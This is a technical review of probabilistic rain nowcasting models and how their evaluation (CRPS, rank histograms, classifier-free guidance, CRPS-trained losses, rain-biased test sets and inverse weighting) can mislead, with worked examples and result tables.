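CRPS is a proper score, but it penalises narrow ensembles only lightly, so an ensemble with too little spread can offset the penalty by being slightly more accurate.

Suppose that, given the radar maps, the outcome follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The next table compares three ten-member ensembles using the usual CRPS estimate.

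| Ensemble | Expected CRPS | Observations outside | Reliability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right centre, right spread | 0.62 | 18% | 0 |
| Right centre, half the right spread | 0.64 | 46% | 0.56 |
| Calibrated, but errors 3% larger | 0.64 | 18% | 0 |

The second and third ensembles have nearly the same CRPS, although almost half the observations fall outside the second one's range. Halving the spread worsens the score by only 3% here, instead of the 8% expected with unlimited members, because the usual CRPS estimate is biased towards narrow ensembles.

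FlowCast may resemble the second ensemble. It had the highest CSI in the comparison, which suggests that it predicts the location of rain well. If so, widening its ensemble might improve both its calibration and its CRPS.

CSI contains almost no information about spread here because Ribeiro and Faganeli Pucer calculated it from the mean of FlowCast's members. They also saved the network at several points during training and kept the version with the highest CSI, so this choice did not favour an ensemble with the right spread.

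In one of their experiments, on a tenth of the SEVIR test data, reducing the steps from ten to one cut the time for an eight-member ensemble from 24 to 2.6 seconds. The CSI hardly changed, from 0.455 to 0.454, but the CRPS rose from 0.0168 to 0.0207. One would expect this if the single step removed most of the spread but kept the mean, as in the cell with equal chances of 0 and 4 mm/h.

In the JWS family, the model with the best CRPS isn't the best calibrated either. The largest model scored 0.0175 and the next largest 0.0176, but the largest model's reliability index was twice as high. Overfitting may be the reason. Wiese and colleagues trained on about 400,000 sequences from only about 16,000 events. Their largest model overfitted unless they first trained it on coarser maps. A network that starts to memorise its training storms learns one future for each past and becomes too confident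 about new storms. The same could have happened to FlowCast, but the published tests don't show whether it did.

### Raising CSI with a single forecast

A flow model can also use a single forecast without special training. The program starts from a mixture of noise and the forecast instead of pure noise. The starting value of $\tau$ is the forecast's share of the mixture.

Suppose the single forecast is 4 mm/h in the cell with equal chances of 0 and 4 mm/h. With a share of 0.2, about 60% of the members end up wet, and with a share of 0.5, 84% do, although the true chance of rain is still 50%. The members agree more closely, which helps when the forecast is right but leaves few dry members when it is wrong.

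Schusterbauer and colleagues tried this with FREUD and EarthFormer's forecasts.

| Share of the single forecast | CRPS | CSI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0190 | 0.386 |
| 0.2 | 0.0198 | 0.444 |
| 0.5 | 0.0219 | 0.446 |
| 0.75 | 0.0233 | 0.434 |

Even a small share raised the CSI above that of either FREUD or EarthFormer alone, so combining the two helped to locate the rain. But the CRPS got worse with each increase in the share.

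Wiese and colleagues repeated the experiment with JWS. Shares up to 0.2 improved CSI, but any share made calibration worse. In tests with small JWS models, they varied the share with lead time, relying more on the single forecast in the first few maps and less in later ones. This improved CRPS, calibration and CSI compared with a constant share, which makes sense because the single forecast is most reliable at short lead times.

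### Classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance pushes each member harder towards what the radar maps suggest. During training, developers sometimes withhold the radar maps, which they did a quarter of the time for JWS. The network therefore also learns to generate typical weather without knowing the current situation. At each step of a forecast, the program calculates the direction with and without the radar maps and exaggerates the difference:

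$$v=v_{\text{without}}+w\,(v_{\text{with}}-v_{\text{without}}).$$

A guidance strength $w$ of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and 1.5 increases the difference by half. Guidance samples approximately from a distribution proportional to the forecast density raised to the power $w$, divided by the density of typical weather raised to the power $w-1$.

In the simulation from the first section, guidance with a strength of 1.5 moves the centre of the ideal forecaster's calibrated bell curve from $\mu$ to $1.2\mu$ and reduces its variance from 1 to 0.8. The guided forecast is too far from climatology and too confident, but its expected CRPS is only 2% worse.

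In rain nowcasting, the distortion is toward heavier rain. Light rain is more common than heavy rain, so maps generated without the radar input mostly show light rain, and guidance moves forecasts away from those maps. Schusterbauer and colleagues found that guidance steadily increased FREUD's average rain and reduced the variance between its members. In CasCast, the average barely changed, but strong guidance produced rain more extreme than any in SEVIR.

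They therefore consider guidance unsuitable for nowcasting and suspect that it raises CSI mainly by adding rain. This is plausible, because a blurred ensemble mean often misses the highest thresholds, and adding rain everywhere can turn some of those misses into hits. Guidance also complicates the SEVIR comparison, since CasCast's published scores include it. With guidance, FREUD's CSI rises from 0.386 to 0.428, close to CasCast's 0.440.

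Guidance raised the CSI of the largest JWS model from 0.418 to 0.458 on SEVIR, while its CRPS worsened slightly, from 0.0175 to 0.0177. Its reliability index hardly changed. (A later section looks at what happens when developers tune guidance on selected cases.)

On MeteoNet, a French radar dataset, the same strength of guidance had a very different effect on calibration. The CSI rose from 0.296 to 0.345 and the CRPS worsened by only 2%, from 0.0138 to 0.0141, but the reliability index went from 0.08 to 0.57. Even without guidance, the four sizes of JWS had reliability indices ranging from 0.08 to 0.39, though their CRPS was similar. A design that is well calibrated on one dataset may therefore be poorly calibrated on another.

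## Networks trained to minimise CRPS

Developers usually train diffusion models on squared error and calculate CRPS only afterwards. JWS includes CRPS in training, and some other recent systems train almost entirely on it. CRPS can serve as a training loss because a program can estimate it from a few ensemble members and calculate how a small change in each member would affect it.

### Pulling members in and pushing them apart

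For each training case, the network processes the same radar maps two or more times, using different random numbers each time to produce a new member. The loss is the CRPS of these members in each cell. It rises with their distance from the observed rain and falls with their distance from each other, so training pulls the members towards the observation while also pushing them apart.

With two members, the fair CRPS is zero if the observation lies between them. Otherwise it is the distance from the observation to the nearer member. A network can't keep this loss at zero by putting one member at zero and the other at an enormous amount, because the two sets of random numbers are independent and nothing ensures that the members fall on opposite sides of the observation. If the network often produces enormous amounts, both members will sometimes be enormous in the same case, and the loss will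 be too.

Without the second term, the loss is the average absolute error of the members. The best forecast for every member is then the median, whatever random numbers it receives, so all members give the same forecast. In the example cell with a 60% chance of no rain, a 20% chance of 4 mm/h and a 20% chance of 6 mm/h, every member would forecast no rain.

The usual CRPS estimate causes a partial collapse because it makes the second term too small. Let $c$ be the size of this term as a fraction of its fair value, which is $1-1/M$ for the usual estimate with $M$ members. If the true chance of exceeding a threshold is $q$ and the network gives it a chance $p$, the expected loss at that threshold is

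$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-c\,p(1-p).$$

For $c$ above zero, this is lowest at $p=\big(q-\tfrac{1-c}{2}\big)/c$, or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range, so a perfectly trained network would learn these chances.

| Second term | Learned chance if the true chance is 20% | If it is 40% | True chances that become zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | Below 50% |
| Usual, 2 members | 0% | 30% | Up to 25% |
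| Usual, 10 members | 17% | 39% | Up to 5% |
| Fair, any number | 20% | 40% | None |

A network trained with two ensemble members and the usual CRPS estimate would forecast 4 mm/h in the example cell 30% of the time and never forecast 6 mm/h. The fair CRPS estimate removes this bias, so developers can train with only two members, which saves memory and computing time.

The fair version also has a weakness, which *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes for a global forecasting network at ECMWF. If all members but one equal the observation, the remaining member can take any value without changing the score. This must happen often with rain. When the observation and nine of ten members are dry, the tenth can have 1 or 100 mm/h and the fair CRPS is still zero. The loss discourages such errors only through cases where several members are wet.

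Their remedy is the "almost fair" CRPS, a weighted average of the fair CRPS (95%) and the usual CRPS (5%). It pulls a lone wet member slightly back towards zero. By the formula above, it also makes a network trained with two members forecast a zero chance of rain when the true chance is 1.25% or less. With ten members, the threshold is 0.25%. This matters little for most purposes, but the chance of very heavy rain in a particular cell may well be that low.

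Networks trained to minimise CRPS are faster than diffusion models because they produce each ensemble member in a single pass, while a diffusion model needs many. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) calls them a useful alternative to generative models for this reason.

### JWS mixes two losses

JWS is a diffusion model, and Wiese and colleagues added CRPS mainly to reduce the number of steps it needs. A flow model trained with squared error learns only the average direction from noise to rain, so a single large step removes the spread, as in the cell with equal chances of 0 and 4 mm/h. JWS has an extra random input, so it can produce different directions from the same noisy map. In that cell, it could learn to send half the members straight to 0 and half to 4 mm/h.

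During training, the network makes three predictions for each noisy map. They share most of the network's layers and separate only near the end, which keeps the extra cost low. The loss is

$$(1-\tau)\times\text{CRPS}+\tau\times\text{squared error},$$

where $\tau$ is again 0 for pure noise and 1 for clean maps. CRPS matters most early on, when many outcomes are possible. Near the end, little uncertainty remains, and the average direction is a good guide.

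As $\tau$ increases, the loss shifts from CRPS to squared error more sharply than is apparent from the formula. The network predicts a clean map, and converting an error in that map to an error in direction divides it by $1-\tau$. The loss therefore equals the CRPS of the predicted maps plus their squared error multiplied by $\tau/(1-\tau)^2$. This multiplier is 0.12 at $\tau=0.1$, 2 at $\tau=0.5$ and 90 at $\tau=0.9$, although the errors themselves shrink as the maps become cleaner.

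Wiese and colleagues compared losses on 512 SEVIR cases. The table gives the CRPS of the finished forecasts.

| Training loss | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error alone | 0.0208 | 0.0197 | 0.0188 |
| CRPS alone | 0.0182 | 0.0183 | 0.0189 |
| Mixture | 0.0183 | 0.0182 | 0.0178 |

The mixture with five steps beats squared error with 50. CRPS alone does as well as the mixture with few steps but gets worse with many. Small steps reproduce the true distribution reliably only if they follow the average direction, and training on CRPS alone doesn't teach the network that direction. An earlier mixture, which needed more tuning, scored 0.0188, 0.0185 and 0.0183.

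Differences of 0.0001 in this table are meaningless, because the CRPS typically varied by about 0.0005 when the researchers repeated an evaluation of this size with different random seeds. The mixture's advantage of about 0.001 at 50 steps is more convincing, particularly if every version was tested on the same cases.

The published training algorithm uses the usual CRPS estimate, although the paper's formula shows the fair one. With three predictions, training on the usual estimate would turn true chances of up to 17% into forecasts of zero. The effect on the finished ensemble is probably much smaller, because each member also starts from its own noise and squared error takes over in the later steps. The effect should be largest when there are few steps. This fits the paper's result that training with six predictions instead of three improved forecasts made in a few steps but worsened those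 made in many.

### IRENE, a recurrent ensemble over Italy

IRENE, which Camilletti and colleagues described in September 2026, is trained to minimise CRPS and does not use diffusion. It has two recurrent networks, each of which handles maps in sequence and carries a memory from one map to the next. The first processes six radar maps covering the past half hour. The second starts from the resulting memory and produces a rain map for every five minutes ahead.

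At each lead time, the second network receives new random numbers on a grid of 32 km squares, drawn separately for each member. It turns them into 1 km detail through a series of finer grids. Because the memory retains the effects of earlier random numbers, the members diverge as the forecast goes on.

The main loss is the almost fair CRPS of ten members, calculated in dBZ. The researchers added a small penalty on the difference between successive maps in each member, to prevent sudden jumps. This penalty does not depend on how much the observed rain changed, so it slightly favours weak or smooth rain. They also trained two variants: IRENE-GAN, which replaces the jump penalty with a discriminator, as in DGMR, and another that keeps the discriminator and adds a penalty for departing from the observed power spectrum.

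All three versions were trained on forecasts up to 60 minutes ahead but tested up to 120. The baselines were ten-member ensembles from STEPS and DGMR. DGMR forecasts only 90 minutes ahead, and the researchers did not retrain it after its original training on UK radar. Its results therefore show how well that trained network transfers to Italy, but are weak evidence of how good its design is.

All versions of IRENE had a lower CRPS than both baselines, STEPS and DGMR, at every lead time. At 120 minutes, the scores were 0.548 mm/h for the basic version, 0.549 for IRENE-GAN and 0.553 for the variant with the spectral penalty, compared with 0.64 for STEPS. DGMR had the highest CRPS throughout its 90-minute forecast, though its score was close to that of STEPS by the end.

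The systems ranked differently on the absolute error of the ensemble mean. DGMR was the worst at 5 minutes, with an error of 0.58 mm/h against 0.32–0.37 for the others, but the best after about 85 minutes. By then its rain had faded in every member, which lowers absolute error. The fading helped its CRPS less, because its members also had too little spread.

IRENE's rank histograms stayed close to flat, even in the second hour, which the training hadn't covered. The lowest rank had about 12% of the observations at short lead times, compared with 9% in a flat histogram, and the highest rank had a similar excess at 90 and 120 minutes. DGMR had 17–20% in each end rank at every lead time, so more than a third of observations fell outside its ensemble.

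But the basic version's maps were too smooth. In a storm over the Ligurian Sea in November 2025, its members showed the heaviest rain as a single blob and lost some of the surrounding light rain after an hour. At 120 minutes, the variation at scales of about 16 km was about a sixteenth of the observed level (12 decibels lower). The two variants' maps were too rough, with about ten times the observed variation at 4 km, and they broke the core of the Ligurian storm into speckles. Yet the CRPS of the three versions differed by less than 1%.

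### Can a loss for single cells teach spatial structure?

The IRENE result is possible because per-cell CRPS is the same whether neighbouring cells are linked or independent, as in the earlier two-cell example. Even a network that draws a single random number for both cells could learn to make them wet together, at opposite times or independently. The outcome depends on the network's design and on which pattern is easiest to learn.

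Alet and colleagues trained their functional generative network (FGN), which forecasts global weather in six-hour steps, to minimise the fair CRPS of two members at each location. For each step, a member draws 32 random numbers, which influence all 87 million output values through weights that every location shares. The network therefore can't give each place its own noise. The researchers speculate that this makes learning how places vary together the easiest way to lower CRPS everywhere. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees this, since a separate network for each location could minimise CRPS and still miss every connection between locations.

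Wiese and colleagues suspect that so few random numbers limit the variety of the forecasts. Over the next hour, rain varies more from place to place than the large-scale weather that FGN predicts, and one map may contain dozens of showers that grow or decay separately. When they trained an FGN on SEVIR, its forecasts became blurrier at longer lead times, and JWS beat it when both used a single pass. These results suggest they may be right, but they tested their own version of FGN, and the only evidence for blurring is example maps.

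A shortage of random numbers doesn't seem to be the only cause of blur. IRENE draws about 65,000 of them for each 256 km map, yet its maps are too smooth. IRENE-GAN produces plenty of fine detail from the same random input, so IRENE's maps are more likely too smooth because CRPS leaves the fine structure largely undetermined.

Camilletti and colleagues explain the smoothness differently. They say that a per-cell loss is lowest when a forecast hedges towards the median, which is true of absolute error but not of CRPS, whose second term removes this incentive. Smooth maps can still give the right distribution in every cell if neighbouring cells rise and fall together across the ensemble members, and the smoothness then does not affect the CRPS.

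*A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) describes a simulation in which the observations and the eight ensemble members are sine waves of equal height, each shifted by a random distance. The fair CRPS is the same for forecasts with the right wavelength and forecasts with the wrong one, because the possible values at any single point have the same distribution whatever the wavelength.

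The same researchers trained one version of AIFS-CRPS with the ordinary per-cell loss. For another, they split each map into a smoothed map and the remaining detail, and added up the CRPS of the two parts. The versions had almost identical per-cell scores, but the one with the ordinary loss had too much fine variation, most visibly in fields that should be smooth. IRENE had too little, so a per-cell loss can leave either too much or too little fine variation.

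Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) compared 12 loss functions in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*. Neither per-cell CRPS nor the energy score of the whole map controlled small-scale variation well. Scoring each spatial scale separately helped considerably, and the weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the choice of score. They used small networks on a grid of roughly 110 km, so the details may not apply to rain on a 1 km grid. ECMWF's operational AIFS ensemble now uses a loss that separates scales.

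FGN's results are the best evidence that a network trained to minimise CRPS at single locations can also learn how those locations vary together. Its CRPS was on average 6.5% lower than that of GenCast, a diffusion model trained on whole maps. Its advantage was slightly larger for pooled CRPS, at 8.7% for averages and 7.5% for maxima. If FGN had learned only the distributions at single locations, its pooled scores should have been worse. A smaller version, trained only on single steps, also beat GenCast on almost every measure. But some FGN maps contain faint honeycomb patterns that follow the network's internal grid, and the researchers think giving the network a few more random numbers might remove them.

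### Testing a network on its own loss

A low CRPS on new weather is evidence that a network forecasts single grid cells well, even if it was trained on CRPS. Because the score is proper, the network can't improve its expected score by hedging. But because training and testing use the same score, any error that CRPS barely penalises will remain after training and have little effect on the test result.

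Comparing CRPS alone can hide a mismatch between an ensemble's spread and its error. AIFS-CRPS had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's physical ensemble for most variables, often by 5–20%. But for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface outside the tropics, its spread was larger than the error of its mean, and the two matched less well than in the physical ensemble. The researchers attribute this to starting conditions that ECMWF had spread out to suit the physical model.

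Rank histograms and spread-skill ratios are therefore more informative about these networks than another CRPS result. JWS's low reliability indices on SEVIR are useful evidence of good calibration because the index wasn't part of its loss. But they don't show that the CRPS loss produced that calibration, because FREUD, which was trained without CRPS, also had a fairly low index, and the comparison of JWS losses reported only CRPS and CSI.

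A rank histogram for single cells can't reveal unrealistic structure, as the nearly flat histograms of all three IRENE versions show. The power spectrum did reveal it, but a spectrum becomes a weaker test once it is part of the loss. The spectral penalty reduced the excess variation at 16 km late in the forecast but increased it at 4 km for most of the two hours. Camilletti and colleagues suspect that the penalty moved the excess to scales it couldn't detect.

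Pooled CRPS, or a rank histogram of average rain over blocks, would test both structure and location. Neither the IRENE nor the JWS paper reports either. Alet and colleagues report pooled scores, but they left precipitation out of their main results because they didn't trust the data they would have scored it against. The strongest evidence that a network can learn spatial structure from a per-cell loss therefore comes from variables such as wind, temperature and pressure, which are much smoother than rain.

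## The same model judged too dry and too wet: an experiment on test sets

A test can mislead even with well-chosen scores if its cases differ from the weather a system meets in continuous use (its deployment distribution). Rain datasets often differ from this distribution because their creators deliberately include extra rain. Ravuri and colleagues sampled the DGMR test set in a way that lowered the share of dry grid cells from 89% to 69% and raised the share with more than 10 mm/h from 0.03% to 0.11%. Whether the extra rain distorts the results depends on how developers choose the added cases and whether they correct for that choice.

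### Checking only the wet cases

The grid cell scored by hand had a 60% chance of no rain, a 20% chance of 4 mm/h and a 20% chance of 6 mm/h. Always predicting 6 mm/h there gives an average CRPS of 4.0 mm/h, compared with 1.28 mm/h for the correct distribution. But if testers score only the occasions when it rained, always predicting 6 mm/h averages 1.0 mm/h and the correct distribution averages 2.12 mm/h.

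In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out that the public tends to ask about forecasts only after a disaster, so a forecaster who always predicts disaster looks good and an honest one looks bad. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 whose mean $\mu$ varied from case to case. The perfect forecaster knew $\mu$, the climatological forecaster did not, and an "extremist" knew $\mu$ but deliberately added 2.5 to it.

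| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Climatological | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist has by far the worst score overall but the best on the largest outcomes. The top 5% of outcomes average about 2.1, partly because $\mu$ was high and partly because of luck that nobody could have forecast. The perfect forecaster's centre is therefore about 1.4 too low on average in these cases, although it is right on average over all cases. The extremist's centre is only about 1.1 too high. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes more predictable, luck mattered less and the perfect forecaster had the best score on the largest outcomes too.

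Reporting wet and dry cases separately doesn't solve the problem, even if all the cases are kept. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation. If a forecaster correctly states a 20% chance of rain every day, the forecasts look much too low on the wet days and too high on the dry ones.

### How selection changes the best forecast

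Most rain datasets include some dry cases, but fewer than they should. Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan showed in 2011 which forecast such a test rewards. Let $g(y)$ be the true probability density of the rain amount $y$, and let $w(y)$ be the chance that testers keep a case with that outcome. If $S(f,y)$ is a proper score for the forecast $f$, the expected penalty from the kept cases is

$$\int w(y)\,S(f,y)\,g(y)\,dy = Z\int S(f,y)\,\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{Z}\,dy,\qquad Z=\int w(y)\,g(y)\,dy.$$

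The right-hand side is a constant times the expected score when outcomes have density $w(y)g(y)/Z$. Because $S$ is proper, forecasting that density, rather than the true density $g(y)$, gives the best expected score. The same argument applies to each set of inputs $x$, such as the latest radar maps, so the best-scoring forecast is proportional to $w(y)\,p(y|x)$, where $p(y|x)$ is the correct forecast.

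Suppose the true chance of rain is 20% and testers keep wet cases four times as often as dry ones. Of every 100 original cases, 20 are wet and 80 are dry, so the testers keep equal numbers of each, and a forecaster gets the best score by saying 50%.

The table compares the two forecasts, assuming a large ensemble that represents each stated chance. Frequency bias is the number of times the members forecast the event, averaged over members, divided by the number of times it happened. It is 1 for the right amount of rain and higher if the forecasts are too wet. Mean-rank bias summarises the rank histogram by rescaling the observation's average rank to run from −1, when the observation is always below the ensemble, to +1, when it is always above. A negative value therefore suggests that the forecasts are too wet, and a positive value that they are too dry.

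| Forecast | Measure | All cases | Kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | Brier score | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| | Frequency bias | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| | Mean-rank bias | 0 | +0.30 |
| 50% | Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | Frequency bias | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| | Mean-rank bias | −0.30 | 0 |

On the kept cases, the forecast that puts the chance of rain at two and a half times its true value scores best on all three measures. The correct forecast appears much too dry.

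The distortion is greatest when the outcome is uncertain. The same selection turns a true chance of 1% into about 4% and one of 80% into 94%, but leaves 0% and 100% unchanged.

Testers can safely select cases using anything the forecaster could have known at the time. If they include extra cases where the 15:00 radar map shows rain nearby, rain still follows 20% of correct 20% forecasts. The average score changes because the cases are harder, but honest forecasts still get the best expected score. Lerch and colleagues add that grouping cases by the forecast itself is safe, which is why a reliability diagram groups forecasts by stated chance, not by outcome.

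### Threshold-weighted CRPS

Testers who care most about heavy rain can emphasise it without discarding any cases. CRPS adds up the Brier score over all rain thresholds, and the threshold-weighted CRPS gives some thresholds more weight than others:

$$\text{twCRPS}=\int_0^\infty v(u)\,\big(p(u)-o(u)\big)^2\,du.$$

The stated chance $p(u)$ and the outcome $o(u)$ are the same as in the CRPS formula. The tester chooses the weight $v(u)$ in advance. This weight depends on the threshold, not on what happened, so the score remains proper.

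The simplest choice is a weight of 1 above some amount $r$ and 0 below it. The score is then the ordinary CRPS, computed after raising every forecast or observed amount below $r$ to $r$. This is an example of a general result that scoringrules' *Weighted scoring rules* credits to Allen and colleagues. With $r$ at 3 mm/h, the members 0, 0, 0, 4 and 6 mm/h become 3, 3, 3, 4 and 6, and a dry observation becomes 3. The score for a dry hour is then 0.24 mm/h, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary CRPS. A false alarm for heavy rain still worsens the score on a dry day, so exaggerating doesn't improve the average score. Over all occasions, the correct distribution averages 0.56 and a constant forecast of 6 mm/h averages 2.2.

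In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the threshold-weighted CRPS for outcomes above the 95th percentile restored the correct ranking of the forecasters. The perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the climatological one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The gap between the first two is small because most cases contribute almost nothing to the score.

This version of the score gives the same value to forecasts that agree above $r$ but differ below it, so it is proper but not strictly proper. A weight that rises smoothly and never reaches zero avoids this problem.

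Focusing on the tail also doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell which forecast is better. In one experiment, Lerch and colleagues compared a correct bell curve with a heavier-tailed one, and statistical tests using weighted scores did no better than a test using the ordinary logarithmic score. But *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* describes simulated forecasts of several variables at once, which could be distinguished only with the weighted scores. The main reason to use a threshold-weighted score is that heavy rain matters more to the user.

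### Two models and two test sets

Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026), in *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, tested how data selection affects a diffusion model for Germany. The model uses three sets of satellite images from the past half hour to produce radar maps for the present and for 15 and 30 minutes ahead. It takes no radar data as input, so the approach could help in places without radar coverage.

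The researchers divided the radar archive into 128 km squares and used a sampling formula adapted from DGMR. They kept a sequence of three radar maps with probability

$$a(y)=\min\Big\{1,\;0.004+2\times\text{average of }\big(1-e^{-y_j}\big)\Big\},$$

where $y_j$ is the rain rate in mm/h in one cell of one map, and the average covers all cells and all three maps. A completely dry sequence has a 0.4% chance of inclusion. One with 1 mm/h in a tenth of its cells has a 13% chance, and one with 1 mm/h everywhere is certain to be included. All three maps are targets of the forecast, so the selection depends on the outcome.

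This rule kept 425,713 of the 6.2 million training sequences from 2015 to 2018. The researchers trained one model on these rain-rich sequences and an otherwise identical one on the same number drawn at random. They then tested both models on two sets of 122,644 sequences from 2020, one rain-rich and one random, using 20 members for each forecast. All the data came from May to October. The random test set represents the weather a system running continuously would encounter in those months.

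The thresholds were 10, 30 and 38 dBZ, or about 0.1, 2.6 and 9.6 mm/h under the conversion used in the paper. The threshold-weighted CRPS is in dBZ and covers values above 10 dBZ. Dry cells would have dominated an ordinary CRPS in dBZ, because their radar values go down to −32.5 dBZ. Forecasting −32.5 dBZ where the radar shows 7.5 dBZ is an error of 40 dBZ, although both mean practically no rain. That is much larger than the 14 dBZ error from forecasting 1 mm/h where 10 mm/h falls.

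| Measure | Rain-rich training, random test | Rain-rich training, rain-rich test | Random training, random test | Random training, rain-rich test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency bias, 0.1 mm/h | 1.54 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 0.59 |
| Frequency bias, 2.6 mm/h | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Frequency bias, 9.6 mm/h | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Mean-rank bias | −0.065 | +0.260 | −0.045 | +0.295 |
| CSI, 0.1 mm/h | 0.198 | 0.363 | 0.171 | 0.299 |
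| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.63 | 3.91 | 0.66 | 4.32 |

The model with rain-rich training forecast rain above 0.1 mm/h 54% too often on the random test set, but appeared to forecast it 31% too rarely on the rain-rich set. The mean-rank bias also changed sign, with 95% confidence intervals of −0.079 to −0.051 on random cases and +0.224 to +0.292 on rain-rich ones. On random cases, the model needed to forecast less light rain and more moderate and heavy rain, but a developer with only the rain-rich test would conclude that it needed to forecast more rain at every intensity.

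The model trained on random cases showed the same reversal, so the training data did not cause it. A reasonable ensemble can be expected to look too dry on the rain-rich set. In the example with a 20% chance of rain, even a correct forecast has a mean-rank bias of +0.30 on the kept cases.

The same model's CSI rose from 0.198 to 0.363 on the rain-rich set. CSI scores from papers that selected their test sets differently therefore aren't comparable, even for the same region and rain threshold.

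To keep dry areas from flattening the rank histograms, the researchers left out cells where the observation and all 20 members were below 10 dBZ. Unlike selection by outcome, this treats the observation like any other member, so a calibrated ensemble still has a flat histogram. On the random test set, raising the cut-off to 20 dBZ (about 0.5 mm/h) removed the negative mean-rank bias, so the finding that the model is too wet applies only to light rain. The difference between the two test sets remained at every cut-off from 0 to 20 dBZ. In Italy, the model trained on rain-rich data showed the same difference seven years after its training period. Its mean-rank bias there was −0.038 on random cases and +0.259 on rain-rich ones.

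### What the training data changed

Selection by outcome also changes what a network learns. Among training cases with the same satellite images $x$, the outcomes follow

$$p_{\text{train}}(y|x)=\frac{a(y)\,p(y|x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 100%. This is the same formula as for the best forecast on a selected test set. If a 20% chance of rain becomes 50% in the training data, a perfectly trained network learns 50%. On a test set selected in the same way it looks perfectly calibrated, and the test gives no hint of the error. (The axial attention network had a similar problem because its training loss gave heavy rain extra weight.)

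The results matched this theory only partly. The model trained on rain-rich cases forecast more rain than the one trained on random cases, at every threshold and on both test sets. But training on random cases removed only 30% of the excess light rain, so most of the excess came from something else about the model. Changing the training data shifted the mean-rank bias by 0.020 on the random test set and 0.035 on the rain-rich one, while changing the test set shifted it by more than 0.3.

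If the theory held exactly, the model trained on rain-rich data would also have been calibrated on the rain-rich test set. Instead, its mean-rank bias there was +0.260 and its frequency bias was well below 1. Metzl and colleagues point out that a network with limited data and computing time may still favour common, lighter rain patterns, even if heavy rain is over-represented in its training set.

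### Undoing the selection

If testers know the chance $a(y)$ of including each case, they can correct the scores by weighting the case by $1/a(y)$, which is called inverse probability weighting. In the example where testers keep all the wet cases and a quarter of the dry ones, each dry case counts four times. The weighted frequency of rain is then 20% again, and the correct forecast has the best expected Brier score.

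Weighting worked well in the German experiment. Using only the rain-rich test set, it gave a light-rain frequency bias of 1.540, compared with 1.541 on random cases, and a threshold-weighted CRPS of 0.635, compared with 0.627. The confidence intervals were about as wide as those from the random set, so weighting caused little loss of precision.

Large weights could be a problem in other tests. A dry sequence in the German set counts 250 times as much as one that was certain to be included. For DGMR's UK test set, the minimum chance of inclusion was 0.002%, which allows weights of up to 50,000. If a model puts a false shower in one of the few dry cases, that error can shift the overall score. To check this for CSI, Ravuri and colleagues also scored five-member forecasts on full radar maps and saw no difference from the weighted results.

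But they did not weight their rank histogram, because the pysteps code they used couldn't apply weights. They wrote that a calibrated ensemble should still produce a flat histogram, which would be true if they had selected cases using only the radar maps available before the forecast. Their formula used 24 maps, only four of which were inputs to DGMR, so a calibrated ensemble would tend to look too dry on the selected cases. In principle, this can be fixed by having each case add $1/a(y)$ instead of 1 to the count for its rank.

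This may explain why the DGMR paper's weighted reliability diagram indicates too much forecast rain while its unweighted rank histogram indicates too little, a discrepancy Metzl and colleagues point out. The two models in the German experiment showed the same contrast between random and rain-rich cases. But the DGMR evidence is weaker because a reliability diagram covers only one rain threshold and a rank histogram covers all amounts, so the two could disagree for other reasons.

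Selection may also have affected the STEPS results described earlier, in which too many observations exceeded every ensemble member. The Swiss, Belgian and Italian tests all concentrated on rainy cases, so even a calibrated ensemble would probably have shown some of this excess. New thunderstorms are still a plausible cause of the rest.

Inverse weighting requires every possible case to have a known, nonzero chance of inclusion. SEVIR, the storm benchmark used to compare diffusion models, doesn't meet this condition. According to *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers*, about 20% of its events come from a US government database of storm reports, and the rest are a random sample that favours heavy rain. Nobody knows how likely a given afternoon was to enter the storm database. *A curated UK rain radar data set* (2025) describes a benchmark that excludes every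 sequence with less than a set total of rain, so it has no very dry cases to give extra weight to.

The low reliability indices of some systems on SEVIR show that those networks learned the dataset's distribution of outcomes well, since the training and test events come from the same collection. That doesn't mean a forecast of a 30% chance of rain would be right in everyday use. FlowCast's U-shaped histogram is still a bad sign, because a network that had learned SEVIR's distribution would have a nearly flat one.

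### Guidance looked best where it did most harm

A developer who thinks a model is too dry might try to make it wetter. Metzl and colleagues tested this on the model with rain-rich training, using classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the input data on each member. They applied guidance strengths of 1 (no change), 2 and 4.

| Measure | Test set | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
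|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-rank bias | Rain-rich | +0.260 | +0.197 | +0.056 |
| | Random | −0.065 | −0.122 | −0.219 |
| Frequency bias, 0.1 mm/h | Rain-rich | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| | Random | 1.54 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Frequency bias, 9.6 mm/h | Rain-rich | 0.23 | 0.71 | 2.25 |
| | Random | 0.69 | 2.14 | 6.47 |
| CSI, 0.1 mm/h | Rain-rich | 0.363 | 0.439 | 0.495 |
| | Random | 0.198 | 0.241 | 0.249 |
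| Threshold-weighted CRPS | Rain-rich | 3.91 | 3.52 | 3.45 |
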